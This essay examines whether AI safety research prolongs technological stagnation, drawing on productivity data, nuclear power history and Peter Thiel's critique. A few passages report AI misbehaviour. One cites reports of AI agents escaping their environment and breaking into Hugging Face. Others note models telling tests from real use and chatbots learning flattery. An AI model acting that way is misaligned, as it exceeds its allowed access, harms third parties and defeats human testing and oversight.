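# AI Safety Research, Technological Stagnation and the Uses of Safety Rhetoric

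## The dispute and its terms

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Governments, universities and the companies that build AI all take part in it. Some critics argue that it prolongs a slowdown in technology that began decades ago, because people who might have built new things spend their careers worrying about them instead. Its defenders answer that building powerful AI without checks risks catastrophe, and that research on the dangers allows development to continue. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the same words in different senses.

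### The basic terms

Stagnation means a lasting slowdown in technological progress. Economists usually measure it by productivity growth, the yearly rise in what an hour of work produces, while others look at particular fields such as energy or transport. Airliners, for example, cross the Atlantic at about the speed they did in the 1960s, and Concorde, which was faster, stopped flying in 2003.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is the fullest recent overview of AI safety research. It divides the field into four areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as specified, monitoring running systems and intervening when they misbehave, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. One method of assessing risks is the uplift study. Researchers give some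 people an AI model and others only an ordinary aid such as the internet, set both groups the same task, and measure how much the model helped. If the task resembles a step towards obtaining a weapon, the amount of help is a measure of danger.

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. One example is inference-time scaling, which lets a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits it with large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Capability research overlaps with safety research. An engineer who stops an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks largely on its own) from deleting the wrong files has made it both safer and easier to sell. This overlap makes it hard to count how much effort goes to each kind of research, and much of the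 later argument depends on such counts.

Alignment, one part of safety research, means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is hard because developers must train on something they can measure, which is only a stand-in for what they want. A chatbot trained on people's ratings may learn to flatter them, because flattery earns high ratings. Solving alignment would still leave other dangers, since a model that does exactly what its user intends will help a user who intends to build a weapon.

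An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The standard AI example is a machine far more capable than people that has goals in conflict with theirs, takes control and cannot be switched off. Olle Häggström, in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), uses "AI safety" mainly for work on such risks and leaves bias, misinformation and privacy to "AI ethics". Casper and Mindermann use the term more broadly, to include cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage suicidal users. A critic who attacks safety research as speculation about doomsday may have only the narrow sense in mind.

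Oversight means checks on developers by someone who can demand information, testing, changes or a halt. For example, outside experts might audit a company's safety procedures and have the power to require changes. Engineers also use "human oversight" to mean a person supervising an AI system, such as by approving each payment an agent makes. A company can supervise its models closely in this way even if nobody oversees the company itself.

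### Research, regulation and a halt

Safety research studies how to make an AI system safe, safety regulation requires someone to make it safe, and a halt stops AI development temporarily or permanently. For example, researchers might discover that a model learns much less about weapons if its developer filters weapons-related text out of the training data. That discovery would not oblige any developer to filter. A law ordering every developer to filter would be regulation, and a ban on training larger models until the filters work would be a halt.

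Researchers often develop safety methods before regulators require them. Casper and Mindermann leave policy research out of their scope, but they say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that better methods will not suffice unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. Regulators can also require tests that nobody yet knows how to do well. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

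People who favour one of the three often reject another. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, agreed that AI needed regulation but did not back the moratorium (Fortune, 2023). Safety researchers are also divided. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, lists advocacy of an "unhelpful pause" among the mistakes that participants commonly named, though they reached no consensus. Häggström (2024) describes a growing feeling in large parts of the same community that alignment research is no longer enough and that capabilities development may need to be slowed. An objection to a halt is therefore not an objection to safety research,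 and evidence for one kind of safety work does not necessarily apply to another.

An AI company can halt development without a government order. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Giving up, going ahead, and going ahead with care

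A society that faces a dangerous technology can give it up, develop it freely, or develop it alongside research on its dangers. Two American technologists discussed all three options in 2000, well before today's AI systems existed.

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued for giving up technologies that were too dangerous in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He had spent his career building software and processors and denied being a Luddite. He worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the engineering of machines on the scale of molecules. He argued that their products could copy themselves, so a single engineered microbe or molecular machine may become billions, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials, guarded information and usually the resources of a state, but the new technologies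 would require only knowledge, so small groups or individuals could cause mass destruction. He added that companies would develop them for profit and had no financial reason to publicise the dangers.

Joy then rejected two other ways of escaping the danger. The first was emigration into space, which would leave most people behind and might carry the danger along. The second was defensive technology. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed a sort of immune system for the living world, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the living world itself, and he thought that defences in general would come too late or would be as dangerous as the things they guarded against. That left relinquishment, a decision not to develop technologies that are too dangerous, which for Joy meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of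 knowledge".

Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. The United States reasoned that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but little to copy, so a country that invented them would be arming its enemies. International conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed. The precedent is weaker than Joy made it, because the Soviet Union joined the biological weapons convention but still ran a large secret programme. Joy admitted that verification would be even harder for commercial technologies, because inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden from legitimate work inside private firms. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

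His timing is also open to question. He thought it quite likely that the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines able to build almost anything atom by atom, would come within 20 years, but it did not. A ban in 2000 would have given up any other benefits of the field to prevent a danger that has still not arrived. His expectation that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 has held up better.

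Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy in the first place, replied in October 2000 with *Promise and Peril* (2000). He accepted that the dangers were real, and said that he often defended Joy against people who thought them impossible. It was the remedy that he rejected. Some of his reasons, taken alone, would support developing the technologies freely:

- The benefits are too large to forgo. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because someone might misuse the same techniques.
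- Competition punishes whoever stops, so that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide" for a company or a nation.
- There is no single thing to give up. Nanotechnology is where miniaturisation leads across the whole of industry, and many unconnected projects pursue it.
- A broad ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, terrorists among them.

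The philosopher Max More made a related objection to Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, arguing that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised such benefits and military power.

Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up a narrow and dangerous part of a technology and keeping the rest. Under one proposed guideline, nanotechnologists would not make anything that can replicate in a natural environment. Under another proposal, a replicator would carry no copy of its own instructions and would have to fetch them from a secure central server each time it replicated, so the server's operators could cut it off. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, police surveillance and defences specific to each technology. He was arguing for developing a technology alongside work on its dangers, so the two men disagreed less than the titles of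 their essays suggest. Kurzweil himself said they disagreed about how broad relinquishment should be.

Kurzweil's evidence that defences can keep up was the computer virus. People had feared that self-copying software would destroy computer networks, but protective software had largely contained it. He put the damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit from computers and networks, without saying how he arrived at the figure. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and replied that this is why people are relaxed about them and that they would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator. But an intense response may still fail. Antivirus firms often learn from infections that have already happened, repair the damage and do better next time. The virus case is therefore good evidence about dangers that people can survive and learn from, but Joy's point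 was that with some technologies even one accident would be too many.

Kurzweil kept to his position. In the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he said that the technologies "cannot be stopped" and that broad relinquishment would only distract people from developing standards and defences quickly. He also called the whole matter a race. *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (Kurzweil, 2023) explained why he had not signed the open letter on AI. He found its threshold too vague, feared that those who paused would fall behind those who did not, and believed that more tailored measures could meet the signers' concerns. Casper and Mindermann judge that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. Proposals for pacing, or slowing frontier development until safety work can keep up, are meant to close that gap.

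### The parties

Stagnation theorists hold that technological progress, at least outside computing, has been slow for decades. One of them, the investor Peter Thiel, has extended the complaint to AI safety. Accelerationists, as Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) describes them, want humanity to expand AI's capabilities as quickly as possible and regard the safety concerns as overhyped. Safety researchers study how AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it, and some of them work for the companies that build the systems. Advocates of a halt want development to stop at some threshold. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, quoted in EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, calls for a ban on AI far beyond human ability until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do both capability and safety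 research. Axios reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

The remaining party is made up of critics, many of them in AI ethics, who think that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now. Their charge assumes that there is a fixed amount of attention, so one cause can gain it only at the expense of another. Häggström, who sympathizes with AI safety, points to two preliminary studies that suggest otherwise. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, after the open letters on AI risk, though other events that year could explain the rise. In the other, an experiment, people who had first encountered safety concerns showed more support for work on AI ethics. Whether safety work takes talent and money away from building depends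 on a similar assumption that these are fixed, but the studies do not test the assumption in that case.

### Two questions

The dispute mixes two questions. The first is whether safety research offers a way to avoid both reckless building and stagnation. The second is whether safety work itself causes stagnation. The answer to both can be yes, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a country has ten reactor engineers, and a new type of reactor takes fifty engineer-years to build. If all ten build, they finish in five years, but nobody knows whether the core can melt. Either the government refuses a licence, or the reactor runs, melts, and leads to a ban on the whole type. If four of the ten study the core while six build, the reactor takes a little over eight years, but it runs safely and keeps its licence. The safety research delays the reactor by more than three years, but without it the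 country would have had a disaster or no reactor. If every project in the country starts giving up four engineers in ten to safety work, and this continues for decades, the safety work causes stagnation, because new technology arrives at about six-tenths of its former pace.

The two answers are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The first compares safety work with a ban or a meltdown, and the second compares it with a world in which all ten engineers build and the reactor happens never to melt down. How much the second comparison should count depends on how likely that good luck was, which is what the parties disagree about most. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely will see mainly the lost years. Both answers could also be no, if safety research is too small to slow anything and too weak to prevent a disaster.

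Casper and Mindermann offer some evidence on each question. They write that uncertainty about safety is holding back the adoption of AI. If so, research that reduces the uncertainty helps AI development. They also judge that investment in capabilities outpaces safety work, which makes it hard to see how safety research could stall AI by its size alone. A critic would have a stronger argument in the rules and public fear that may follow from the research. Casper and Mindermann make both claims, however, in a document whose stated purpose is to draw more investment into safety research, so the claims need support from people with less at stake.

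## What stagnation is and how much of it fear explains

The complaint that safety work prolongs stagnation assumes that technology has stagnated and that fear did much to cause it. Economists have measured the slowdown fairly carefully, but the role of fear is much harder to establish, and the argument for it relies heavily on the example of nuclear power.

### Three versions of the thesis

In his 2011 essay *The End of the Future*, Thiel argued that technology had fallen short of the hopes of the 1950s and 1960s in many fields. Travel had become faster for centuries, from sailing ships to jets, until Concorde's retirement reversed the trend. Oil cost more in real terms than in the crisis of 1979–80. Nuclear power, which in 1954 had come with the promise of electricity "too cheap to meter", had lost to environmentalism and worries about the spread of nuclear weapons. Thiel also treated the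 stagnation of real wages and incomes since 1973 as an indirect sign that science and technology had slowed, because economic growth is easier to measure than scientific progress. Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* reprints this argument.

Peter Thiel exempted computing from the stagnation he described. In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen in 2015 that innovation had stalled in "the world of atoms, not bits". His first explanation was that governments regulated atoms but not bits. Starting a software company might cost $100,000, whereas getting a new drug approved in the United States might cost a billion. He added that failure discourages people. No sane parent, he said, would encourage a child to study nuclear engineering, so a field with a bad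 record loses people who might have improved it.

Cowen had published his own version, *The Great Stagnation*, in 2011. He argued that the United States had grown rich on "low-hanging fruit": free land, the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and clever children who had never had the chance to get an education. By the 1970s Americans had used up most of these sources of growth, and the typical family's income grew much more slowly afterwards. Cowen expected new sources to appear eventually.

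Robert Gordon, an economic historian, was gloomier in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argued that the century from 1870 to 1970 was special because its main inventions could happen only once. Getting running water, electric light and a car changes a household's life more than any later improvement to them. Computers and the internet brought a second, smaller burst of growth that lasted about ten years. Gordon expected an ageing population, stalled education, inequality and public debt to hold down living standards from then on.

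Lists of disappointing technologies are easy to dispute, since anyone can draw up a list of impressive ones. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) treats the whole thesis as a myth. Some of Thiel's examples also look weaker now. In 2011 he expected solar power to remain much more expensive than oil, but the price of solar panels then fell by about 90% in a decade. Economists therefore prefer a single measure for the whole economy.

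### Total factor productivity

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the amount of output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. Its growth is what remains of output growth after subtracting the growth of the inputs:

TFP growth ≈ output growth − (capital's share × capital growth + labour's share × labour growth)

*Total factor productivity, 2025* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports, for example, that capital in American private business outside farming grew by 2.7 per cent in 2025 and labour by 1.1 per cent. With capital weighted at a little under 0.4, the combined inputs grew by 1.7 per cent. Output grew by 2.6 per cent, so TFP grew by 0.8 per cent, allowing for rounding.

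Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is more familiar than TFP, but it also rises when workers get more equipment. It grew by 2.2 per cent in 2025, and additional capital contributed 0.9 points of that, more than TFP did.

TFP is an imperfect guide to technology. According to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a St Louis Federal Reserve data page, it also reflects efficiency, economies of scale and shifts of resources between industries. TFP is more useful over decades than from one year to the next.

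| Period | US TFP growth, per cent a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 0.5 | Gordon |
| 1920–1970 | 1.9 | Gordon |
| 1970–1994 | 0.6 | Gordon |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0 | Gordon |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4 | Gordon |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Gordon and the Bureau cover somewhat different parts of the economy, so small differences between their figures mean little, but the drop after 1970 is large. The output from a fixed quantity of labour and capital grows about 2.6-fold in fifty years at 1.9 per cent a year, but only by about a third at 0.6 per cent.

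The slowdown in growth after 2004 seems to be real, even though output figures count free things poorly, including much of what people get from the internet. In a 2017 paper, Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested whether this undercounting could explain the slowdown. He calculated that normal growth would have added some $2.7 trillion to American output by 2015, and found that plausible estimates of the missing value of digital products fell far short of that. It is a slowdown from an exceptional half-century, though. On Gordon's figures, growth since 1970 has been about as fast as it was between 1890 and 1920.

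### The rival explanations

Cowen and Gordon both think that the easy discoveries came first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tried to measure how much harder later ones have become. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by each researcher's productivity, and estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had fallen by nearly half, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41, halving roughly every 13 years. On that trend, a country must double its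 research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

A second group of explanations concerns demand and population. Firms that expect few new customers invest little and have less reason to try new methods, and an ageing country produces fewer young researchers and founders. Weak demand fits the years after the 2008 financial crisis quite well but fits the 1970s poorly, since prices were rising fast then. The second slowdown also began around 2004, before the crisis.

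Others blame institutions, as Thiel himself does in part. He wrote that a letter from Einstein would now get lost in the White House mail room, and that the government could no longer start the Manhattan Project, let alone complete it in three years. On this account, the state and the universities have lost the ability to organise large projects, whether or not anyone fears the results.

The remaining explanation is fear expressed as regulation. The best general evidence for it comes from American factories. In a 1987 study of 450 manufacturing industries, the economist Wayne Gray found that productivity slowed more in industries that received a great deal of attention from the workplace-safety and environmental agencies, both founded around 1970, than in those that received little. He estimated that the two agencies accounted for about 30 per cent of the slowdown in manufacturing productivity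 during the 1970s. But productivity statistics include the cost of a smokestack filter and leave out the benefit of cleaner air, so part of the measured loss went toward something people wanted.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If regulation is the main cause, progress should slow mostly in regulated fields, costs should jump when the rules change, and countries with lighter rules should pull ahead. If ideas are getting harder to find, each advance should take more effort even in unregulated fields. Chipmaking is close to unregulated, and the effort behind each advance rose 18-fold. That is hard to reconcile with the view that fear explains most of the slowdown, although the chip industry kept advancing because companies were free to hire more and more researchers. Institutional decay is harder to isolate. A laboratory whose scientists spend half their time on grant applications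 also needs more people per discovery, so Bloom's data can't distinguish it from a laboratory working on harder problems.

Timing also doesn't settle how much of the slowdown fear explains. The United States created its agencies just before productivity slowed in the 1970s, but the oil shock came then too, and productivity slowed across the rich world under quite different rules. A technology that worked before the slowdown and then became more expensive is a better test, because the difficulty of finding new ideas can hardly explain its decline.

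### Nuclear power as the test

American companies were building commercial reactors by the 1960s. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, calculated in 1981 that the real cost per kilowatt of new American reactors rose 142 per cent between 1971 and 1978. Critics of regulation often blame the rule that operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", known as ALARA.

The rule rests on the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, carries a proportionate risk of cancer. Whereas a fixed limit lets an engineer stop once the plant meets it, ALARA requires the engineer to keep adding shielding, filters or remote handling as long as a further reduction is reasonable. The engineer Jack Devanney argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that this works as a ratchet. If nuclear power becomes cheaper than coal, the operator can afford more protection, so more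 protection becomes reasonable and the cost advantage disappears.

American regulators did define "reasonable" in dollars in one area. A 1975 rule on releases from reactors valued each person-rem avoided (a unit of dose added up over everyone exposed) at $1,000. A filter that cost $1 million and saved 500 person-rem would have cost $2,000 for each one, so the rule would not have required it. ALARA also deals mainly with everyday exposure, while many of the expensive requirements of the 1970s concerned accidents. These included backup cooling, earthquake resistance, and paperwork to trace every safety-related part. Some were based on knowledge of a hazard as much as fear of one, because they followed real events. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables that controlled safety equipment, and regulators later made plants keep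 redundant cables apart. In May 2025 a presidential order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both ALARA and the assumption about small doses.

In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen, a strong supporter of nuclear power, gave a very high estimate of what safety rules added in total, concluding that regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant. He reported that new requirements during the 1970s raised the steel in a plant of given size by 41 per cent and the piping by 50 per cent, and that the real cost of labour and materials about doubled over the decade. Construction also stretched from about seven years to twelve, which doubled the final bill again through interest and rising prices. But his method attributes almost all of the increase to regulation, including whatever poor management and scarce skilled labour contributed.

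In a 2020 paper in the journal *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used itemised cost records to trace which nuclear plant components became more expensive and why. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers at recent plants achieved as little as a thirteenth of the output that the industry's estimates assumed. Regulation can also raise soft costs, since a crew still needs supervising while it waits for an inspector or rebuilds a wall to meet a new rule. The study therefore does not give an exact share for regulation, but it makes Cohen's attribution of nearly the whole increase to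 safety rules difficult to defend.

Weaker demand growth and higher interest rates also mattered. American electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year before 1973, but it grew far more slowly after the oil shock, while interest rates climbed. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Most of this trouble began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which is often cited as the moment when public fear killed the industry. Thiel also blames proliferation, but its effect was narrower. Concern about proliferation led President Carter to give up reprocessing spent fuel in 1977, which hurt advanced reactor types but not ordinary ones.

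France and South Korea built ordinary reactors for less than the United States did. In a 2016 study, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs rose steeply, French costs rose much less, and South Korean costs fell by about half between the first reactors and those of the 2000s. Both France and South Korea follow the international version of ALARA, so the rule alone cannot account for the difference. France had one state-owned utility, which ordered long series of nearly identical reactors from one supplier. South Korea also repeated a standard design and never stopped building for long, so the same crews moved from one site to the next. In the United States, dozens of utilities ordered custom plants, and regulators changed requirements during construction, when changes cost much more than at the design stage.

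The comparison has weak points. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues objected in 2017 that the study left out interest, which makes slow construction more expensive, and that no one had independently audited the Korean figures. South Korea also had a scandal in 2012 and 2013 over forged safety certificates for reactor parts, so its costs may have been low partly because some safety requirements were not met. France lost its advantage after a long pause in construction. Its Flamanville reactor joined the grid in 2024, twelve years late and at about four times the first cost estimate. Stable rules and steady practice seem to matter more than lenient rules.

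Even if fear alone had kept nuclear power expensive, that would explain little of the national slowdown directly. Americans spend a little under 2 per cent of GDP on electricity. A standard approximation of an industry's effect on national productivity multiplies its sales, as a share of GDP, by its own productivity gain. If cheap reactors had halved the cost of all American electricity, the gain would have been roughly 1 per cent of GDP. Spread over fifty years, that is about 0.02 percentage points a year, whereas TFP growth fell by 1.3 points after 1970. J. Storrs Hall, in *Where Is My Flying Car?*, argues for a less direct effect. Energy use per person stopped rising in the 1970s, and he argues that this prevented the development of machines that need a great deal of power, such as flying cars. The approximation leaves out inventions that nobody made, but because nobody made them, nobody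 can say how large that loss was.

### What the shutdowns cost

Germany and Japan closed reactors that were already built, so the dispute about construction costs does not apply to them. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut 8 of its 17 reactors almost immediately and closed the last 3 in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied the years to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant records to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. A 2019 draft estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution and a total cost of $12 billion a year. The published version of 2022 lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion, still mostly from deaths. In both versions, the cost far exceeded any benefit the researchers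 could justify from a lower risk of an accident and less nuclear waste.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan stopped its reactors one after another, until none was running by May 2012. Imported fossil fuel replaced nuclear power, and electricity prices rose most in the regions that had depended most on reactors. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used those regional differences to estimate how far people cut their electricity use, and then how many more died in very cold weather because they heated their homes less. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28 per cent of the population. The evacuation around Fukushima had caused roughly 1,200 deaths, and projections of eventual deaths from the radiation ran to about 130. The national toll of higher prices was therefore probably well above that of the accident, even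 before counting deaths from the extra fossil fuel pollution. Japan's industry ministry estimated the cost of replacement fuel at about ¥3.6 trillion for the 2013 fiscal year by multiplying the missing nuclear output by the fuel's price.

Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato used a simpler method to study both countries in a 2019 paper. They multiplied amounts of electricity by each fuel's average deaths per unit, and estimated that Germany and Japan could have prevented 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. Their figure is larger partly because they compared the shutdowns with a deliberate policy of closing coal and gas plants first, while Jarvis and colleagues compared them only with what would have happened in the market without them.

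These estimates are the best evidence that fear of a technology can do more harm than the technology itself. But they measure deaths and fuel bills, and we can infer little from them about the pace of invention. Japan's shutdown also followed a meltdown, so better flood protection at one plant might have kept the others open.

### Whether AI has ended it

In 2015 Thiel told Cowen that AI felt "slightly overhyped", and that the natural way out of stagnation was for information technology to start changing the physical world. By June 2025, in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he put AI at roughly the scale of the internet in the late 1990s. He thought the internet had added perhaps one percentage point to yearly growth for ten or fifteen years, and doubted that a second boost of that size would end the stagnation. Gordon's figures support that doubt. During the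 internet decade TFP growth rose by about half a point but stayed well below its pace of 1920 to 1970, and then dropped to 0.4 per cent.

American labour productivity has grown faster recently, by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019 against 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6 per cent in the headline is an annualised rate for a single quarter, and such rates vary widely from quarter to quarter. Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* (November 2026) reported a rise of 2.1 per cent over the whole year, which is slower than the 3.0 per cent of 2024.

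Average TFP growth depends heavily on the starting year. FRED's figures show growth of 3.9 per cent in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic, then −1.1, 1.6, 1.5 and 0.8 per cent in 2022 to 2025. The average for the three years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is 1.3 per cent, which looks like a revival, but including 2022 lowers it to 0.7 per cent, barely above the rate before the pandemic.

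AI probably explains little of the improvement in productivity so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Federal Reserve, judged that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. The review nevertheless expects large and lasting effects, because AI is spreading widely, prompting further inventions and continuing to improve. Higher productivity need not mean faster growth. Exame's *Crescimento artificial* (September 2026) reported an analysis by the research firm Gavekal, which found that output per hour had risen in 13 of 14 quarters while GDP growth stayed near its long-run average of 2.3 per cent, partly because the workforce was shrinking.

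Thiel's comparison may be too low if AI begins to do research. *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, thinks AI could "supercharge idea generation" and hold growth well above its long-run average, though many of his colleagues are less optimistic. In Bloom's terms, AI would let research effort keep doubling without a matching increase in the number of scientists. If that happens, TFP growth should climb towards 1.9 per cent and stay there for longer than the ten years it did with the internet.

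## The charge that safety work replaces building

Peter Thiel came to criticize AI safety after he was disappointed by a charity he had funded in the 2000s, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The small American charity was built around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher. In January 2023 Thiel told the Oxford Union, a student debating society, that the institute had turned against the technology it once wanted. He has since argued more generally that fear of AI leads to stagnation and tyranny. Other critics have made similar charges on different grounds.

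### The institute Thiel funded

*Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes part of the speech. Thiel recalled that around 2003 people thought a machine smarter than any human would be somewhat dangerous, but expected that hard work would make it friendly. He described the institute then as "accelerationist", wanting faster progress and a little care. By 2015 its members no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard, and the group reminded him of an "escapist Burning Man camp". He concluded that it had gone from transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings through technology, to something Luddite. As proof, he cited an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy on the grounds that humanity was not going to solve alignment.

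The institute's history supports part of this. Yudkowsky helped found it in 2000 to build a machine smarter than people, and soon. At the time he believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and then do it. He gave up that belief within a few years. In 2001 the institute published his *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length attempt to specify goals that would keep such a machine benevolent, and by 2006 he was writing about AI as a threat to human survival. Thiel's best-known early gift, an offer to match donations up to $100,000, also dates from 2006, when the institute already worked mainly on safety.

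The institute's remedy changed later. In the 2000s it hoped to build a friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one. It then turned to mathematical research on how a safe system might work, and in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first and seek an international halt to frontier development. Thiel was right that the institute came to want AI slowed, though he put the start of its worry too late. The post he used as proof should also be read with caution, because Yudkowsky published it on 1 April and played on the date in the text, although his pessimism was sincere.

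Yudkowsky came closest to welcoming stagnation itself in a June 2013 forum post, *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI stood for "friendly AI"). He reasoned that economic growth speeds up the development of powerful AI more than the work of making it safe, because many teams can build AI at once, while safety depends more on a few people having one insight after another. If safety needs twenty years of thought at any growth rate, and dangerous AI arrives in thirty years under slow growth but in fifteen under fast growth, then safety is solved ten years before dangerous AI arrives in the slow case and five years after in the fast case.

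On this view, the great stagnation might be good luck. Yudkowsky raised this as a question, and said that deliberately slowing growth would not be the best use of anyone's effort. The model also leaves out the possibility that a poorer world would have more conflict, with governments racing each other to build AI.

The institute's safety work may not have replaced any building, since it never employed more than a few dozen people and its early software plans produced no working AI. It may even have helped other people build AI, the opposite of what Thiel suggests. Two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met Thiel through the institute's 2010 conference, and he became one of their first investors. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

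### Thiel's argument

After Oxford, Thiel put the argument in religious terms. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a false saviour who rules the world shortly before its end. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), Thiel discussed two early twentieth-century novels, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist takes power. He complained that both plots have a hole, because the Antichrist wins the world over with hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember. Thiel thinks there has been a better explanation since 1945. People now fear weapons that could destroy everything, so the Antichrist could take over by constantly talking about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul.

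Thiel named candidates for the Antichrist in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) reports that he described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. He also called critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". AFP relied on recordings that the *Washington Post* had reviewed.

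The argument does not depend on the theology. Without it, and with material from Thiel's 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, it runs as follows:

1. When an economy stops growing, people can gain only at each other's expense, and politics becomes nastier and more authoritarian.
2. Progress has stalled almost everywhere outside computing, so AI is the main source of growth that is left.
3. People who are frightened enough of catastrophe will accept a power that controls dangerous technology everywhere.
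4. Such a power would stop progress and become a tyranny that nobody could escape or reverse.
5. Therefore people who spread fear of AI and ask for worldwide limits on it are helping to bring about stagnation and tyranny, whatever they intend.

Thiel treats AI as dangerous, but he claims that a society with no growth is more dangerous. In the first half of the interview, which the Hoover Institution (2024) published separately, he judged that effective altruists were winning the Silicon Valley debate about AI's dangers. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and its donors fund much AI safety research. He took autonomous weapons particularly seriously, because a drone with a human operator can be jammed and armies will want to remove the operator. He also argues that world government belongs on the list of existential risks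 because it could not be undone.

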